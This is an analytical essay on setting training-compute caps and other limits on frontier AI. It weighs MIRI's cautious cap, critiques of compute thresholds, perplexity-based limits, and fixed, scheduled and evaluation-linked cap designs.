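MIRI says that the world should have the most advanced AI it can without greatly increasing the risk of catastrophe. Setting the cap too low would waste a great deal of value, and setting it too high would be very dangerous. Nobody knows how much compute is too much. MIRI compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the driver should brake hard.

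A hypothetical example shows how much a margin helps. Suppose that in December 2026 the compute needed for some unseen capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁹ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, and that it falls tenfold each year. The table gives the chance that a training run at a fixed cap could produce the capability, if nobody learns anything more in the meantime.

| Fixed cap (FLOP) | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
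|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 10²⁵ | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 10²⁶ | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 10²⁷ | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Each year of progress adds as much risk as raising the cap tenfold. In December 2026, raising the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds 20 percentage points to the risk, so the higher cap is worth it only if the benefit of the new models it allows exceeds a fifth of the harm from the dangerous one. If the harm is human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, no plausible benefit would be enough, even if the higher cap added only 1 percentage point. If the harm is that one more developer has a model like those already on sale, the higher cap could easily be worth it. The argument for a wide margin is therefore much stronger for capabilities that no model has yet shown than for those that existing models already have.

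MIRI's premises are less secure than the calculation suggests. One is that nobody has much idea where the danger begins. But developers have already trained many models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI itself believes that today's frontier models aren't yet dangerous in the sense it cares about. MIRI's answer is that better algorithms and data would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more capable by the time a treaty took effect. How strict the cap needs to be therefore depends on how much progress happens before the treaty, and on whether the treaty's research restrictions work afterwards. If they did stop progress, a cap chosen to allow for two more years of it would be stricter than necessary from then on.

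Another premise is that the losses from a low cap are bearable because existing models stay in use. That limits the losses at first, but they grow for as long as the halt lasts, and Scher and colleagues say it could last for decades. They acknowledge that their draft would give up beneficial capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and cede the US lead in AI. It would also restrict specialised research. The biology models ESM3 and Evo 2 each used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so neither could be trained again without an exemption. The draft invites exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A generous medical exemption might cover these biology models, but they are also the models whose misuse a general cap does least to prevent.

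There seems to be no independent estimate of what the models a cap would forbid would be worth. Without one, the argument for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁵ depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be, so people who disagree about that will disagree about the cap.

The benefit also depends on which countries take part. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A country that accepts a very low cap faces all the drawbacks but gets little of the protection if its rivals don't join.

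### Compute as a measure of risk

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects to compute thresholds in general, arguing that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so any fixed threshold will soon be misplaced. Small models often beat much larger ones, as when the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Scaling laws predict how well a model will predict text, not what it will be able to do, and they are least reliable over the long periods that policymakers need to forecast. Hooker allows that some abilities are more predictable, such as generating code, where performance has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute.

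She also points out that no government gave a scientific reason for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. She argues that fixed thresholds work in medicine because quantities such as birth weight hardly change from one decade to the next, whereas compute and performance change every year.

The evidence since 2024 mostly supports her. GPT-5 triggered biological safeguards and GPT-4.5 did not, although GPT-5 used less training compute. Her objection is also more serious for a cap than for the reporting thresholds she was criticising, because a cap that covers a harmless model keeps everyone from getting it, while a testing threshold takes some of the developer's time and money.

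One reply is to use compute only as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that developers test every model above a compute threshold and that governments restrict a model only if the tests show danger. Testing every new model would burden start-ups, and most of the models tested couldn't be dangerous. The article suggests a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute people then expected GPT-5 to use. Governments could raise it if nothing dangerous appeared.

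OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each generation, so a regulator might have expected GPT-5 to take about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and set the filter at 2 × 10²⁶, halfway between GPT-4 and that figure on a logarithmic scale. That filter would have missed GPT-5 and probably all four models that developers flagged in 2025. A filter at 10²⁵ FLOP would have caught them, along with almost every other leading model. Compute can work as a filter if the threshold is low, because a false alarm leads only to a test, but a cap has no second stage that could correct a false alarm.

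Hooker proposes thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines several measures of risk. She suggests that regulators examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, comparing biological models with other biological models. Governments already use moving thresholds in other fields, such as the EU's at-risk-of-poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income.

This remedy suits audits but not caps. A percentile rule always selects some models, however safe the year's models are. It would also move a compute threshold in the wrong direction. Each year, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold, while the compute needed for a given capability has fallen about tenfold. At these rates, after two years a threshold that followed the largest runs would have risen 25-fold and the compute needed would have fallen 100-fold, so the ratio between them would have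 grown by a factor of 2,500. Transformer acknowledges in a footnote that raising the threshold keeps attention on the frontier, while lowering it follows dangerous capabilities as they spread to smaller models. A cap meant to prevent a particular capability has to be lowered as the compute needed for that capability falls.

### Limits on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based on perplexity instead of compute. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is usually given as a logarithm, which is the same quantity as the loss in scaling laws. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and agree not to go below a certain value until researchers have reached a stated safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor what models are doing. He expects new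 and transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

A limit on loss would avoid part of the problem with a limit on FLOP, because a model that predicts text better thanks to a new algorithm would reach the limit with less compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought loss was a much better measure than compute alone for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

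But loss leaves out post-training and elicitation. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without reducing its perplexity. He also acknowledges that developers use different test data and that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 910. If one splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The second would seem far past a limit of 0.68 although it predicts no better. Measuring loss per character would remove that difference.

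Do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, reports that Pachocki did not give a first limit or a starting date. The proposal also does not specify which capability a limit would prevent. It is closest to MIRI's approach to unseen capabilities, since both would keep a limit in place until it is safer to develop beyond it.

### Fixed, scheduled and evaluation-linked caps

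An authority that sets a compute cap also has to decide how the cap will change. A fixed cap stays the same until the parties renegotiate. A scheduled cap falls by a set factor each year. The authority lowers an evaluation-linked cap when a test shows that a capability needs less compute than before.

The difference between a fixed and a scheduled cap comes down to how long the safety margin lasts. Let m be the margin at the start, meaning the compute needed for the capability divided by the cap. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year and the cap by a factor of s, the margin lasts

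t = log m / log(r / s)

years when r is greater than s, and indefinitely otherwise. For a margin of 50, that gives:

| Cap | Requirement falls 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Lowered 3-fold a year | Indefinitely | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Lowered 10-fold a year | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | 5.6 years |

A fixed cap suits a temporary halt, or an agreement that also slows algorithmic progress, such as MIRI's draft, which limits research. It works better for capabilities that models have not yet shown than for those they have, because a margin between the cap and the compute a capability requires can absorb a year or two of algorithmic progress. A capability already near the cap has no such margin.

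Limits on research could also be less drastic than a ban. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose reducing the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making models more capable, in their example from 66 to 20 percent. They think auditors could keep the error in a company's reported share to about 6 percent, but only with more safeguards than their basic method has. A cut of that size would probably reduce r, though perhaps not by much, since many past innovations needed little compute.

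A scheduled cap suits a capability whose compute requirement is falling at a fairly well-known rate. Critical cyber capability might qualify if OpenAI disclosed Astra's compute. The parties would agree on all the reductions at once instead of arguing over each one. Lowering the cap too slowly would eventually use up the margin, while lowering it too fast would forbid more and more useful models. For example, if the cap falls 10-fold a year while the requirement falls 3-fold, a margin of 50 grows to about 1,850 in three years.

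The schedule also needs a lower limit, because small training runs are hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 or more H100-equivalent chips, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. This figure comes from one study, in which a classifier found every facility above that size and missed every one below it. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s at 35 percent utilisation would need about eleven months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, 33 days for 10²⁵ and three days for 10²⁴. A cap that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls tenfold a year would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Intelligence agencies may do better than satellites, but Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a determined country might hide a site of up to 100,000 chips. An authority that wants a very low cap therefore has to know where nearly all the chips are before the agreement starts.

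A cap linked to evaluations uses the published results most directly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an expert panel revise the cap, and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without full approval from Parliament. The white paper also recommends a large safety margin because evaluations are imprecise. This kind of cap suits capabilities that some model already has, since tests can track only those.

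A cap tied to a capability score could fall abruptly. If an authority had tied its cap in May 2025 to the score that Claude Opus 4 reached on Epoch's general index, it would have had to lower the cap four months later. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp then scored higher with 13 to 53 times less compute, and the cap would have had to fall by the same factor. The authority would know this only because DeepSeek disclosed its model's size and training data. A developer that trains an unusually efficient model would have a reason to keep its compute secret, since disclosure would lower the cap for everyone, including itself. The rule would therefore work only if developers had to disclose their compute to the authority.

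For a capability that no model has yet shown, the authority could tie the cap to an earlier warning sign, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. For automated AI research, the sign might be a sustained doubling of a developer's research speed. But the authority would need to act before the doubling, because by then the developer has the model and there is already a sign that the compute needed is falling faster.
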